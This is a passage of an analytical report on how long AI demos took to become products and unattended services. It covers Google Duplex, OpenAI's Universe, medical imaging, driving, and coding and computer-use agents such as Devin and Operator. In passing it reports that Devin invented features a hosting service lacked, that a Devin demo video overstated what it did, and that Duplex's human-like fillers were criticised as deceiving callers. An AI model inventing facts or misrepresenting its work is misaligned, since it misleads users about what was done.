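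The recordings are enough to date the first working demo to May 2018, but they are poor evidence of reliability because Google chose which calls to play. Reporters first watched a fully automated booking from the restaurant's side a year after the demo.

### Telling people they are talking to software

The demo also caused an ethical dispute. Fortune (2018) reported that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line. Two days after the demo, Google promised that the finished service would identify itself. Bloomberg reported that executives told employees Duplex would, in certain places, warn people about recording. Several US states, including California and Florida, prohibit recording a phone conversation without consent.

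Google kept the "ums" in Duplex's speech. Scott Huffman, who ran engineering for the Google Assistant, told The Verge that when Google tried a plainly digital voice, "we got a lot of hangups" and more bookings went unfinished. Scientific American quoted this explanation and argued that once the software has identified itself, the human-sounding pauses no longer deceive anyone. That seems right for the automated calls, but Google also had people making calls. According to VentureBeat, the software announced that it was automated, while the human operators said only that they were calling from Google and that the call would be recorded. Anyone who had heard of Duplex could easily mistake one of these operators for the machine.

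### People behind the product

Google first released Duplex to the public on or about 21 November 2018, when Engadget's *Google's conversational Duplex AI rolls out to some Pixel owners* (2018) reported that a small group of Pixel phone owners in a few cities had access. The service was free, booked only restaurants and spoke only English. VentureBeat's reporters tried it, and every booking that Duplex agreed to make succeeded. They filmed one call from inside a San Francisco restaurant. On 26 November they added a correction saying that a person had been speaking throughout the filmed call, which Google described as part of a "manual baseline", a set of calls that it gave to people.

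In March 2019, Google extended Duplex to all Pixel phones in 43 states, with other phones to follow (Huffman, *Book a table with the Google Assistant across the country*, 2019). Two months later, New York Times reporters tried to book tables with Duplex at more than a dozen restaurants (*Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, 2019). They made four reservations, and people placed the calls for three of them. One caller denied being a robot, and Google confirmed that he worked in a call centre.

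Google told the newspaper that people started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the others. Software therefore handled about 64% of calls (0.75 × 0.85) from beginning to end.

The newspaper concluded that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans", which goes further than Google's figures. If people started a quarter of all calls and the calls were independent, people would start at least three out of four about 5% of the time. But two of the three calls started by people went to the same Tibetan restaurant, and Google said it might have lacked signals that this restaurant took reservations. Four bookings are too few to disprove the 25% figure, although they show that the share of calls started by people could be much higher for some restaurants.

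The fourth call was impressive. The manager of a Korean restaurant kept asking the software to repeat the date and the party size, then asked whether there would be children. The software replied that it was booking for a client and was not sure.

Google said it used human callers when it was unsure whether a business took reservations, or when the person asking for a table might be a spammer. The newspaper suggested that Google might also be using the calls to collect training data. That is plausible, since VentureBeat had reported that operators labelled the transcripts Duplex learned from.

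| Date | Stage | People's part in the calls |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Recorded demo | Software completes "the majority" of tasks alone |
| Summer 2018 | Tests before release | Operators take over one call in five |
| November 2018 | Limited release, restaurants only | Software makes most calls |
| May 2019 | Wider release on Android phones and iPhones | People start 25% of calls and join 15% of the rest |
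| October 2020 | More than a million bookings since launch | People take part in 1% of calls |

The last row comes from Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, which credits the improvement to advances in speech recognition and language understanding. The mix of calls had also changed. In 2019 Google began using Duplex on a large scale to phone businesses about their opening hours and update their listings, and by October 2020 it had made over 3 million such updates. Asking about opening hours is easier than booking a table, so the fall from 36% to 1% probably overstates how much better Duplex became at making bookings.

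### What the operators did to the dates

Duplex users got a table whether the software or a human operator made the call, so Google could release it about six months after the demo, when the software still needed help with one call in five. Without operators, the businesses would have had to deal with the failed calls. They had not asked to take part, and many would probably have started hanging up.

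People still made some Duplex calls from start to finish, which saved no labour, so the release is a poor date for automation. Waymo's remote workers, by contrast, leave the driving to the car. Only Duplex's fully automated calls count as unattended use. These began with the release in November 2018 for some bookings and made up almost all calls by October 2020, two years and five months after the demo.

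Outsiders could not reliably tell whether a person or the software had made a call. VentureBeat's reporters had watched a call and still credited it to the software, and the user's phone showed the same confirmation either way. Jerry Kaplan, who lectured on AI at Stanford, told The New York Times that the human involvement was like the footnotes in a television advertisement, which "contradict the marketing message". Anyone trying to establish when a service became automated needs to know how much of the work its staff do, and companies have little incentive to publish that. Google gave its 2019 figures to reporters who were already asking who had made their calls.

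### Duplex on the web, and later phone calls

At its 2019 developer conference, Google announced that Duplex would also work on websites, starting with cinema tickets. According to 9to5Google, the Assistant asked for the user's preferences and then moved through the cinema's purchasing pages in the Chrome browser. By October 2020, Duplex could also book rental cars, and Google was testing it on shopping and food orders. Google said some of the tasks Duplex took over had up to 20 steps.

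Google ended support for Duplex on the Web in December 2022. MobileSyrup quoted Google as saying it was responding to feedback from users and developers. Wiggers's *Google shuts down Duplex on the Web* suggests other reasons, including brands' discomfort at having Google between them and their customers, and a reported plan to spend less on the Assistant for devices that Google did not make. Neither is a technical failure, and Google has not confirmed either. Duplex on the Web counts as a product that was released and then withdrawn.

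Google brought back automated phone calls in another form on 30 January 2025, when it began testing a feature that phones local businesses to ask about prices and appointments, according to The AI Track's *Google Rolls Out Business Calling and Deep Search in AI Mode*. Malik (2025) reported in *Google rolls out AI-powered business calling feature* that Google opened the feature to everyone in the United States on 16 July, although PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search* put the coverage at 45 states. The first businesses it called were pet groomers, dry cleaners and car repair shops. Each call opens with a statement that it comes from an automated system acting for a user, as critics demanded in 2018.

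By November 2025, Google could also phone shops to ask whether a toy or gadget was in stock (Google, 2025). In March 2026, it still offered the price calls only in English, to signed-in adults in the United States, according to Google's help page. These calls cover more kinds of business than the 2018 demo did, but they only collect information and leave the booking to the user. A wrong price wastes a little of the user's time, which is less serious than a wrong booking that can leave a restaurant with an empty table.

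Both tasks in the original demo reached the public, restaurant bookings after about six months and salon appointments by October 2020, when Google listed them among Duplex's services. This doesn't show that automated calls became routine. A million bookings in 23 months is about 1,400 a day, and nobody has published the total number of tables people book by phone for comparison.

### Universe and World of Bits

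OpenAI had tried something far more general 17 months before the Duplex demo. Universe, released on 5 December 2016, was a platform on which a single agent could in principle learn any task that a person can do on a computer. Each program ran on a remote desktop, and the agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements (OpenAI, *Universe*, 2016). It needed no access to the program's code, so the same agent could play a game or edit a spreadsheet.

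The release had about 1,000 environments, mostly simple browser games. It also had 80 small web tasks, called Mini World of Bits, which ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. In a more realistic task, the agent had to search for a given flight on a copy of a real booking site. OpenAI hoped that agents would later manage email and calendars, look things up online and do paid piecework, which is close to what companies now offer.

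The results were much more modest. OpenAI's starter agent learned to play the video game Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People playing the same version, which ran at four times normal speed, scored −11. On web pages, the agents were mostly still learning to use buttons, lists and sliders.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. In a game, points arrive often enough to guide the learning, but a web task may give no reward until the last click. If a task takes ten clicks with ten possible choices each time, random clicking would find the right sequence once in ten billion attempts, and until then the agent would have nothing to learn from. OpenAI avoided this problem on some browser tasks by having agents imitate recordings of people.

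In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) extended the web tasks by paying crowdworkers to write questions answerable on a real website and to demonstrate the answers with a keyboard and mouse. They saved the web traffic so that agents could practise on a copy that never changed. The agents, trained by imitation and then by reward, completed a range of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

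### Why the web agents stalled

Researchers made progress on the small tasks for a while. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, identified the lack of early rewards as the main obstacle, because one mistake in booking a flight or replying to an email can ruin the whole sequence of actions. A year later, *Learning to Navigate the Web* reported 100% success on several difficult tasks without human demonstrations. Its agent trained on instructions that another program generated, and handled forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions.

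Those were still artificial pages, and interest faded. A textbook chapter, Packt's *Web Navigation*, calls Mini World of Bits "commonly overlooked and a bit abandoned". Perfect scores on it did not lead to software that could use ordinary websites, which have unfamiliar layouts and require an agent to understand phrases such as "return flight". Agents that had learned only from clicking did not understand them.

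Karpathy, who worked on the project at OpenAI before going to Tesla, later described it to Patel as "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". He had been suspicious of games and wanted an agent that could do office work, something like an accountant. He thinks the agents failed because they had too little reward to learn from and were not built on a language model. Today's developers train a language model first and then teach it to use a computer.

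OpenAI's later work supports him. The team that built the ChatGPT agent gave its computer-use part the codename "World of Bits 2". They kept the old idea of rewarding an agent for the final result, but started from a large model that could already complete basic tasks. Casey Chu, a member of the team, told interviewers that the training used something like 100,000 times as much computing power, which he said was a rough figure. Because the starting model and the computing power both changed, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

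Duplex had avoided the problem by staying narrow. Google's engineers knew in advance what a restaurant call would be about, had recorded conversations to train on, and could have a person take over when the software couldn't continue. OpenAI wanted a single agent that worked on every website, so it couldn't use these shortcuts.

### Do the web agents count as demos?

OpenAI's Universe showed agents playing games and operating parts of web pages, but email and calendars remained plans, so it does not count as a working demo of web use. World of Bits fits best as a separate, weak early demo, dated August 2017. Its agents completed some tasks on copies of real websites, and the evidence is at least as strong as it was for pix2code. *Learning to Navigate the Web* offers firmer evidence because it tested its agent on new instructions, but it used only synthetic pages.

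General agents that operate a screen, keyboard and mouse reached the public with Anthropic's computer use in October 2024 and OpenAI's Operator in January 2025. The first release came a little over seven years after World of Bits, and for most of that time nobody had a working agent to turn into a product.

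## The measured times compared, and what explains them

The first web agent open to the public came seven years after World of Bits, while Google Duplex took its first public bookings six months after its recorded demo. Most cases fall between these two. In the ten cases where both dates are known, the median time from demo to first release was about two years. The median time from demo to unattended use was about four and a half years, after allowing for the cases that have yet to reach it.

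### Twelve cases side by side

Each row starts from the demonstration that an observer at the time would probably have chosen as the starting point. For driving, this is the ride in Austin rather than the 1995 drive across the United States. For eye screening, it is the expert-level score of 2016 rather than the weaker test of 2008. "More than" marks a censored case.

| Task | First demo | First release | Unattended use | Routine use | Demo to release, years | Demo to unattended use, years |
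|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface pictures to code | May 2017 | September 2023 | Not by late 2026 | No share published | 6.3 | More than 9.5 |
| Chest X-rays | November 2017 | Not dated | 2022, normal images only | No share published | Unknown | About 4.5 |
| Mammograms | 2019 at the latest | 2019 | September 2026, normal images only | Roughly half of German screening, 2026 (checked) | Unknown | 7 or more |
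| Diabetic eye screening | 2016 | April 2018 | April 2018 | Not by 2023 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Contract review | February 2015 | February 2015 | Not by June 2026 | No comparable count | 0 | More than 11.3 |
| Ranking lawsuit documents | 2009 at the latest | By 2011 | February 2012 | 19% of surveyed lawyers, 2022 | About 2 | About 2.5 |
| Taxi driving | October 2015 | December 2018 | October 2020 | Parts of three US cities | 3.2 | 5.0 |
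| Translating web pages | 2014 | September 2016 | September 2016 | From release | About 2 | About 2 |
| Synthetic speech | September 2016 | October 2017 | October 2017 | From release | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Code completion | 2020 | June 2022 | Programmer accepts each suggestion | One to four years after release | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Booking by phone | May 2018 | November 2018 | November 2018, some calls | No share published | 0.5 | 0.5 |
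| Web agents | August 2017 | October 2024 | Not by release | No share published | 7.2 | More than 7.2 |

This comparison covers code completion and web agents only up to their release, because their later history is that of the agents shown since 2022. Scan reading has no lag between demo and release, because products whose output a person checks already had approval before CheXNet.

Four of the eight dates for unattended use cover only part of the task. The software for chest X-rays, mammograms, eye screening and lawsuit documents works alone on the cases it classifies as clear, and people handle the rest.

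| Interval | Cases | Reached the later milestone | Median, years | Range, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo to release | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 to 7.2 |
| Release to unattended use | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 to more than 11.3 |
| Demo to unattended use | 12 | 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 to more than 11.3 |

There are too few dates for routine use to calculate a median. Neural translation and speech became routine on release because they replaced something people already used, while the older mammogram software took roughly a decade after approval to reach about three-quarters of American mammograms. For code completion, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only a range. The answer also depends on whether use is measured by people or by working hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use came to only 0.5%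 to 3.5% of working hours.

### Counting the cases that are still waiting

The eight cases that reached unattended use took a median of 2.25 years. Including the other four at their minimum lags raises the median to 3.5 years. Both figures are too low because neither includes the additional time those four will take.

Survival analysis corrects for this by multiplying the shares of waiting cases that remain after each arrival. After half a year, one of twelve cases had arrived, so 11/12 remained. After 1.1 years, one of the remaining eleven arrived, leaving 11/12 × 10/11, or 83%. Code completion leaves the calculation after two years without counting as an arrival, so the next step starts from seven cases instead of eight.

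| Years since demo | Still waiting just before | Reached unattended use | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | Phone booking | 92% |
| 1.1 | 11 | Speech | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | Eye screening, translation | 67% |
| 2.5 | 7 | Lawsuit documents | 57% |
| 4.5 | 6 | Chest X-rays | 48% |
| 5 | 5 | Driving | 38% |
| 7 | 4 | Mammograms | 29% |

The share still waiting falls below half at 4.5 years, the median. The estimate stops at seven years because no product arrived after a longer wait and the three remaining cases are all censored. The estimate is also very uncertain, since Greenwood's formula, the usual error estimate for this method, puts the share still waiting after five years between about 9% and 67%. Even that range assumes a random sample of AI demos, while these cases are famous ones with good records.

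### Moving a date or dropping a case

Driving took 25 years to reach unattended use if counted from 1995, rather than five, and eye screening took ten years if counted from 2008, rather than two. Together, these earlier start dates raise the median time to unattended use from 4.5 to 7 years. The median time to release stays at two years.

The measured time also depends on which launch is chosen as the end date. Product Hunt lists launches by Uizard, the company behind pix2code, in December 2018, May 2019 and February 2021, so pix2code took 1.6, 2.0 or 3.8 years to become a product.

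Dropping any single case leaves the median time to unattended use between 4.5 and 5 years, but dropping several similar cases changes it much more. The median rises to seven years without translation, speech and phone booking, and falls to two and a half without interface code, contract review and web agents. A history compiled by working backwards from finished products would probably have left out those last three cases, making automation look almost twice as fast.

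### When it pays to stop checking

Suppose a system gets a share p of its results wrong, each uncaught error costs L, and checking one result costs c. Without checks, the average loss per result is p × L. With checks that catch every error, the cost is c. Replacing a bad result costs the same either way, so it cancels out. Unattended use is cheaper when

p × L < c, which is the same as p < c ÷ L

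The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised factories to test incoming parts only if testing cost less than fixing the faulty ones later. In an example from his book, cited in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a faulty one cost $30 to fix later. Testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. The actual rate was 0.015%, so testing wasted $17.76 on every 60-circuit television.

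The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the rule works, and nobody has measured them.

| Task | Error rate (p) | Cost per error (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cost of checking (c) | Cheaper choice | Break-even error rate (c ÷ L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated web page | 10% | $0.05 | $0.005 | $10 | Don't check | None, even if every page is wrong |
| Contract | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $150 | Check | 0.75% |
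| Scan | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 | $20 | Check | 0.004% |

The contract software would have to become about seven times as accurate before the lawyer's check stopped paying for itself, and the scan software 25 times as accurate. Under Deming's rule, a company checks everything while the error rate is above break-even and nothing once it falls below. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar abrupt switches in a model where workers choose how thoroughly to check. A product can therefore improve steadily for years under full supervision and then lose that supervision almost at once, without any sudden technical advance.

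If an error has probability p and causes a loss L, and checkers catch only a share d of errors, checking saves p × d × L on average. Unattended use is worthwhile when that is less than c, the cost of checking. Some mammogram readers trusted the old software's marks and missed cancers it had not marked, so their d was lower than people had assumed.

Easy checking helps a product get released but delays its unattended use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators found customers early because people can judge the results with almost no effort. Code suggestions and mock-ups were easy to sell for the same reason. But when checking takes so little effort, people gain almost nothing by dropping it, so it is worth keeping unless errors are very rare or harmless.

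A product can fail to be useful if checking its output takes too long. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a firm that uses AI for a task only if the computing plus the human time for review and correction costs less than having a person do the work. As review time approaches the time the task takes a person, the most the firm would pay for computing falls to zero.

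### Checking only the doubtful results

Deming's all-or-nothing rule assumes that nobody can tell in advance which results are likely to be bad. Software that can estimate its own chance of error can pass only the doubtful cases to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes Chow's rule, under which a model does this when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from passing the case on. Eye screening and mammogram reading became partly unattended in roughly this way, well before the software could have handled every patient.

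Whether this works depends on how reliable the software's confidence is. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on six kinds of financial paperwork in three set-ups, running each of the 72 combinations three times. Of these, 57 passed a demonstration test, which required one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 passed a production test, which required 99% accuracy, identical answers on repeated runs, genuine citations and a confidence score that separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration test, 22 failed the production test partly or wholly because of inaccuracy, while the other three were accurate enough but failed on other requirements.

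When a tool gave no confidence score, a reviewer had to check all of its output. Asking the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut that share to 49%, and errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 combinations. Having the tool also check its own work cut the share to 44%, but it then took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 combinations. Ahuja alone set the production standard. Four of the six tasks used clean, computer-generated documents, so results on real paperwork would probably be worse.

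### Why the rule does not fully cover driving

A safety driver has to watch the whole trip, so checking the car's driving costs as much as paying someone to drive. By the cost rule, that is a reason to remove the driver early. Suppose a five-mile ride costs $10 in safety-driver wages and an injury crash costs $200,000. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, crashes would cost an average of $3.77 a ride. Removing the driver would save money even if the car crashed two and a half times as often as people do.

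No company could have run a service on that basis for long. Applying the rule requires knowing the error rate, but serious crashes are so rare that Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to measure its own. The rule also treats errors as separate losses to the company, but pedestrians bear much of the harm without having agreed to the risk, and every car in a fleet runs the same software. One crash ended Cruise's service, so the loss was the whole business, and estimating L from injury claims alone would have missed nearly all of it.

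### Testing the proposed causes

The harm an error can do explains fairly well which products were used without human review. Translation and speech, where a mistake usually does little harm, were used this way from release, while contract review and mammogram reading were not. Harm is less useful for explaining release dates. Contract review went on sale at once because people could check the results, and interface code took six years even though its errors did little harm. Eye screening is an exception to the pattern for human review, since it is used without review although a missed case can lead to blindness. But the patient is due back in a year, and the software caught all 16 of the most advanced cases in its trial, so many of its mistakes would be recoverable.

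The cases most clearly contradict the explanation that products were delayed by the need for prior approval. Interface code, contract review and web agents had the longest waits in the table, and none of them needed a regulator's permission, apart from the licence LawGeex obtained in Utah to sell legal work. The FDA took three months to decide on IDx-DR. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that safety limits how quickly high-stakes uses are adopted and that regulation often enforces the limit. Medical imaging fits that account, because regulators approved checked use early and unattended use late. But part of that delay was spent gathering evidence that hospitals would have wanted anyway.

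Companies can sometimes remove the liability problem by contract. IDx-DR's maker accepted responsibility for mistakes, and clinics could then use the test without a specialist, but they still used it on only about 0.1% of Americans with diabetes. Liability helps explain why lawyers and radiologists sign off on software's work, but it does little to explain why nobody sold sketch-to-code software in 2019.

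New software spreads faster when it fits into existing work. Google's users had nothing to install, and Copilot was a plug-in, but eye screening needed a camera that most practices lacked. Fit did not help LawGeex much, since few legal departments bought its software even though it read contracts they already handled. Fit is also a poor guide to whether software can be used unattended. Copilot fitted well into its users' work, but they still rejected most of its suggestions.

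Low returns explain some of these failures. Saving an hour or two on each batch of NDAs doesn't justify writing a playbook, and at $45.75 a test, it takes a long time to recover the price of a camera. Yet driving had the largest potential return of all and still took five years from its best early demo to become a product. Buyers may also have good reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms deciding when to adopt AI while it keeps improving, and finds that waiting is rational if a better system is likely and a trial would teach little that carries over to it. A legal department that ignored contract software in 2018 could choose among general assistants five years later. That delay looks sensible in hindsight, although probably few departments planned it.

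A narrow scope helps a product reach users sooner, but later it also keeps people employed. Duplex and IDx-DR came into use quickly because Duplex was restricted to a few kinds of call and IDx-DR to one disease and one camera. OpenAI's Universe, which was meant for anything a person can do on a computer, made little progress for years. In radiology, a program that finds one condition leaves the radiologist to look for all the others.

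Easy test inputs are the best warning sign of a slow release. pix2code was trained and tested on generated screens, and the early web agents mostly on artificial pages. These two tasks took the longest to reach release. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from the records company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. However, favorable conditions do not always mean a long wait. Google chose which Duplex calls to play, but the product came out in six months because operators made up for the software's failures.

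Twelve cases are too few to show how much each of these seven causes matters, particularly since harmful errors, prior approval and liability so often occur together. But one counterexample can refute a general claim, and interface design refutes the claim that AI reaches the market quickly wherever errors are harmless and nobody regulates it.

### Three routes from demo to product

Some demos became products because the same kind of system, often from the same company, improved until people could rely on it, as happened with driving, eye screening and Duplex. These systems were released between half a year and about three years after a strong demo, and the remaining work was on rare failures, evidence and operations. An outsider could follow their progress by watching error rates, miles driven or the share of calls that needed a person.

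In interface code and web agents, by contrast, a general model overtook the specialised system. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes AI methods as a ladder on which each rung reduces the programming needed for a new task. pix2code needed its own training data and layout language, but GPT-4 needed only a photograph and a request. The same happened in contract review, although it was sold as a product from the start. General legal assistants arrived eight years after LawGeex's first product, and LawGeex's original business was gone within months. In such cases, the specialised system's rate of improvement is a poor guide to when the task will be automated, because the date depends on research elsewhere.

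Translation, speech and code completion were added to products people already used. They took one to two years to go from demo to product, most of it spent making the models fast and cheap enough.

A forecaster can sometimes identify the third route in advance by checking whether a product for the task already exists and whether its owner can swap in the new model. The other two routes are harder to tell apart. In 2018, for example, Microsoft's Sketch2Code seemed to be on its way to maturity.

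### Older technologies

Earlier inventions usually took longer, though researchers measured different intervals. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied 32 household products sold in the United States, from vacuum cleaners to mobile phones. They measured the time from the last patent before launch to the first year of substantial sales. The median was 7 years and the mean 8.3, ranging from 0 for the electric knife to 23 for the dishwasher. The interval did not shorten over the century.

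Products that required people to change their habits, such as the dishwasher, tended to take longest. Eye screening in primary care has a similar problem. The paper also shows that such dates are imprecise. Its main table puts the electric knife's invention and launch in 1963, but its source list gives a patent date of 1965, which would make the lag negative. The dates may differ because one is a filing date and the other a grant date.

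Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, followed 13 technologies from the first laboratory prototype. The median was 18 years to market and 32 years to widespread use, defined as 20% of the technology's peak. Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years, against 35.5 for those that needed a new market. This fits how quickly translation and speech were deployed, but the comparison covers only five replacements and four new-market products, and two of those four, cash machines and video recorders, took under 30 years.

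LED lights had not reached 20% after 24 years, but Gross and colleagues entered 24 as if they had. Treating that case as censored, meaning longer than 24 years, raises the median for all 13 technologies from 32 years to 39. A single case can shift the median this much because so few technologies lie near the middle of the list.

The AI systems' median of two years from demo to release is much shorter than the 18 years from prototype to market. Part of the difference is real, because software needs no factory and a company can send it to existing customers overnight. Part arises because the household products and energy technologies are timed from a finished invention or a laboratory prototype, while many of the AI cases are timed from a strong demo that followed years of weaker ones. Automated driving took longer than 18 years. Its first paid rides came 23 years after the 1995 crossing, and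 after 31 years it still accounts for about one in every 10,000 miles that Americans drive.

Kohli and colleagues studied only successful products, partly because data on failures are hard to find, and Gross and colleagues did the same for similar reasons. Their medians are therefore for products that succeeded, and an inventor with a new prototype could not have known whether it would.

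## How fast agent demos since 2022 became products

Dated records exist for two kinds of AI agent shown since 2022, those that operate a computer through its screen and those that write software. Screen-operating agents took about two years to go from public demo to release, and coding agents took about nine months. Both lags fall within the range of the older cases, whose median was about two years. But these agents went on sale while still failing most test tasks, and people still approve many of the important results.

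### Using a computer through its screen

On 14 September 2022 the start-up Adept posted videos of ACT-1, a model that carried out typed requests in a web browser. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) describes a Chrome extension that gave the model its own version of the page and let it click, type and scroll. In one video, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a customer-records program. Adept had sped up the videos and gave no success rate, so, like Google's Duplex recordings, they can be used to date the demo but show little about how often the model worked. Adept did not offer ACT-1 for sale at the time.

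Anthropic was the first company to let outsiders use such an agent. On 22 October 2024 it opened a test version in which developers could direct Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look at a screen, move the cursor and type, much as OpenAI's Universe had let agents do in 2016. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advises developers to start with low-risk tasks. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with a browser agent for American subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent became part of ChatGPT on 17 July 2025.

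Operator's model took a screenshot, reasoned about the next step using the earlier screenshots, then clicked, scrolled or typed, repeating these steps until it judged the task finished or needed the user. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer tasks, where people complete 72.4%. Three months earlier, Claude had scored 14.9% and the next-best system 7.8%. On WebVoyager, a set of mostly simple tasks on live websites, OpenAI's model scored 87%.

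OpenAI also published the results of ten attempts at each of several everyday requests. Operator's model succeeded all ten times at entering a shopping list in a to-do app, but only three times at finding a townhouse in Seattle that met a buyer's conditions. When asked to find a London concert hall for a given day and price, it succeeded eight times if the user spelled out the hours and suggested checking the site's filters, and three times without those hints. Ten attempts are a small sample, but the results suggest a demonstrator could easily make the agent look reliable by choosing the right wording.

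Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's 2026 model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The new score is not comparable with the human result on the first OSWorld, which was almost the same, because the benchmark has changed.

### Devin and its critics

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin. GitHub's Copilot suggested code while a programmer typed, but Devin took a whole assignment and worked on it with its own code editor, browser and command line. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, reported that it resolved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults and feature requests in public software projects. The best earlier system without human hints had resolved 1.96%. Cognition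 admitted users only from a waiting list.

One of Cognition's videos showed Devin doing a paid job from Upwork, a freelancing website. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel, reviewed the video and concluded that Devin had not done the advertised job. He said it had written faulty code and then fixed its own mistakes. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* adds that the client later released a video supporting Brown. The SWE-bench result was better evidence than Cognition's video, because software tests determined which answers counted as correct.

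Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024. AlternativeTo's *Devin is now generally available for engineering teams at $500/month* (2024) lists its intended uses, which were much narrower than a software engineer's job: small frontend bugs, first drafts of code changes, and limited refactoring. Users were told to keep sessions to about three hours.

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report giving Devin 20 tasks from their own work at the research company Answer.AI. Devin failed 14 and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive. TweakTown's 85% failure rate counts the inconclusive tasks as failures. With so few tasks, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. In one task, they asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that did not allow it. Devin spent more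 than a day trying and made up features the service did not have.

Devin's failures wasted more time than a rejected Copilot suggestion. One member of the team spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. The three also found no pattern in which tasks would work, so they could not give Devin only the tasks it could complete.

A user at Liquid AI also called Devin disappointing at first but kept the subscription after learning to expect it to do 30% to 50% of a job (*Thoughts on Devin after four months*, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that adoption had nonetheless stalled by April 2025, and blamed buggy code, the high price and many rivals, including a more autonomous Copilot. Cognition responded that month by cutting the entry price to $20.

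### Coding agents in late 2026

Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025, and the models behind such agents improved quickly. In October 2024, seven months after Devin's demo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. When GPT-6 Astra came out in 2026, the engineers who write Latent Space tried it on their own practical work and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

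Companies now spend enough on these tools to need spending controls. In October 2026 Cognition advertised controls that divide a firm's AI budget among its engineers according to how efficiently they use it. That month Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". According to Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, Cognition said that business use of Devin grew 50% a month for six months. That would be about an elevenfold increase, though from an unstated starting point. These figures show rapid growth but not the share of programming that agents do.

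### The lags

| Task | Demo | Release | Lag | Success rate near release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser or computer | ACT-1, September 2022 | Claude's computer use, October 2024 | 2 years 1 month | 14.9% on OSWorld |
| The same, for consumers | ACT-1, September 2022 | Operator, January 2025 | 2 years 4 months | 38.1% on OSWorld |
| Software assignments | Devin, March 2024 | Devin, December 2024 | 9 months | 3 of 20 tasks in the Answer.AI test |

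Two tasks are too few to test the older pattern well, and the lag again depends on where the count starts. The lag to computer use is more than seven years if counted from World of Bits, the 2017 web agent, but zero if counted from each maker's own announcement, since Anthropic and OpenAI released their agents the day they announced them. ACT-1 is the better starting point because it was the first of these demos built on a modern large model, so the later products were attempts at the same thing.

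Devin went from demo to product the same way Google Duplex and IDx-DR did, with one company improving one system. The first releases for computer use and interface code each came from a general model. Operator soon became part of ChatGPT and reached its existing users, as neural translation had in Google Translate.

These agents could do less of their intended work when they went on sale than most earlier products could. IDx-DR caught 87% of cases in its trial, and Google replaced its translation system only after the new one had beaten it. The computer-use agents failed most OSWorld tasks, and Devin failed most of the tasks that testers at Answer.AI gave it. Companies could still sell the agents because customers could watch them, stop them or discard their work. The lags were not longer partly because the makers required less of a product before releasing it.

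### Three tests of finished work

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, or $600 each on average. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work, such as a 3D model, an animation or a data analysis. People then compare the result with a paid professional's work. A project counts only if the agent's version is at least as good, with no partial credit.

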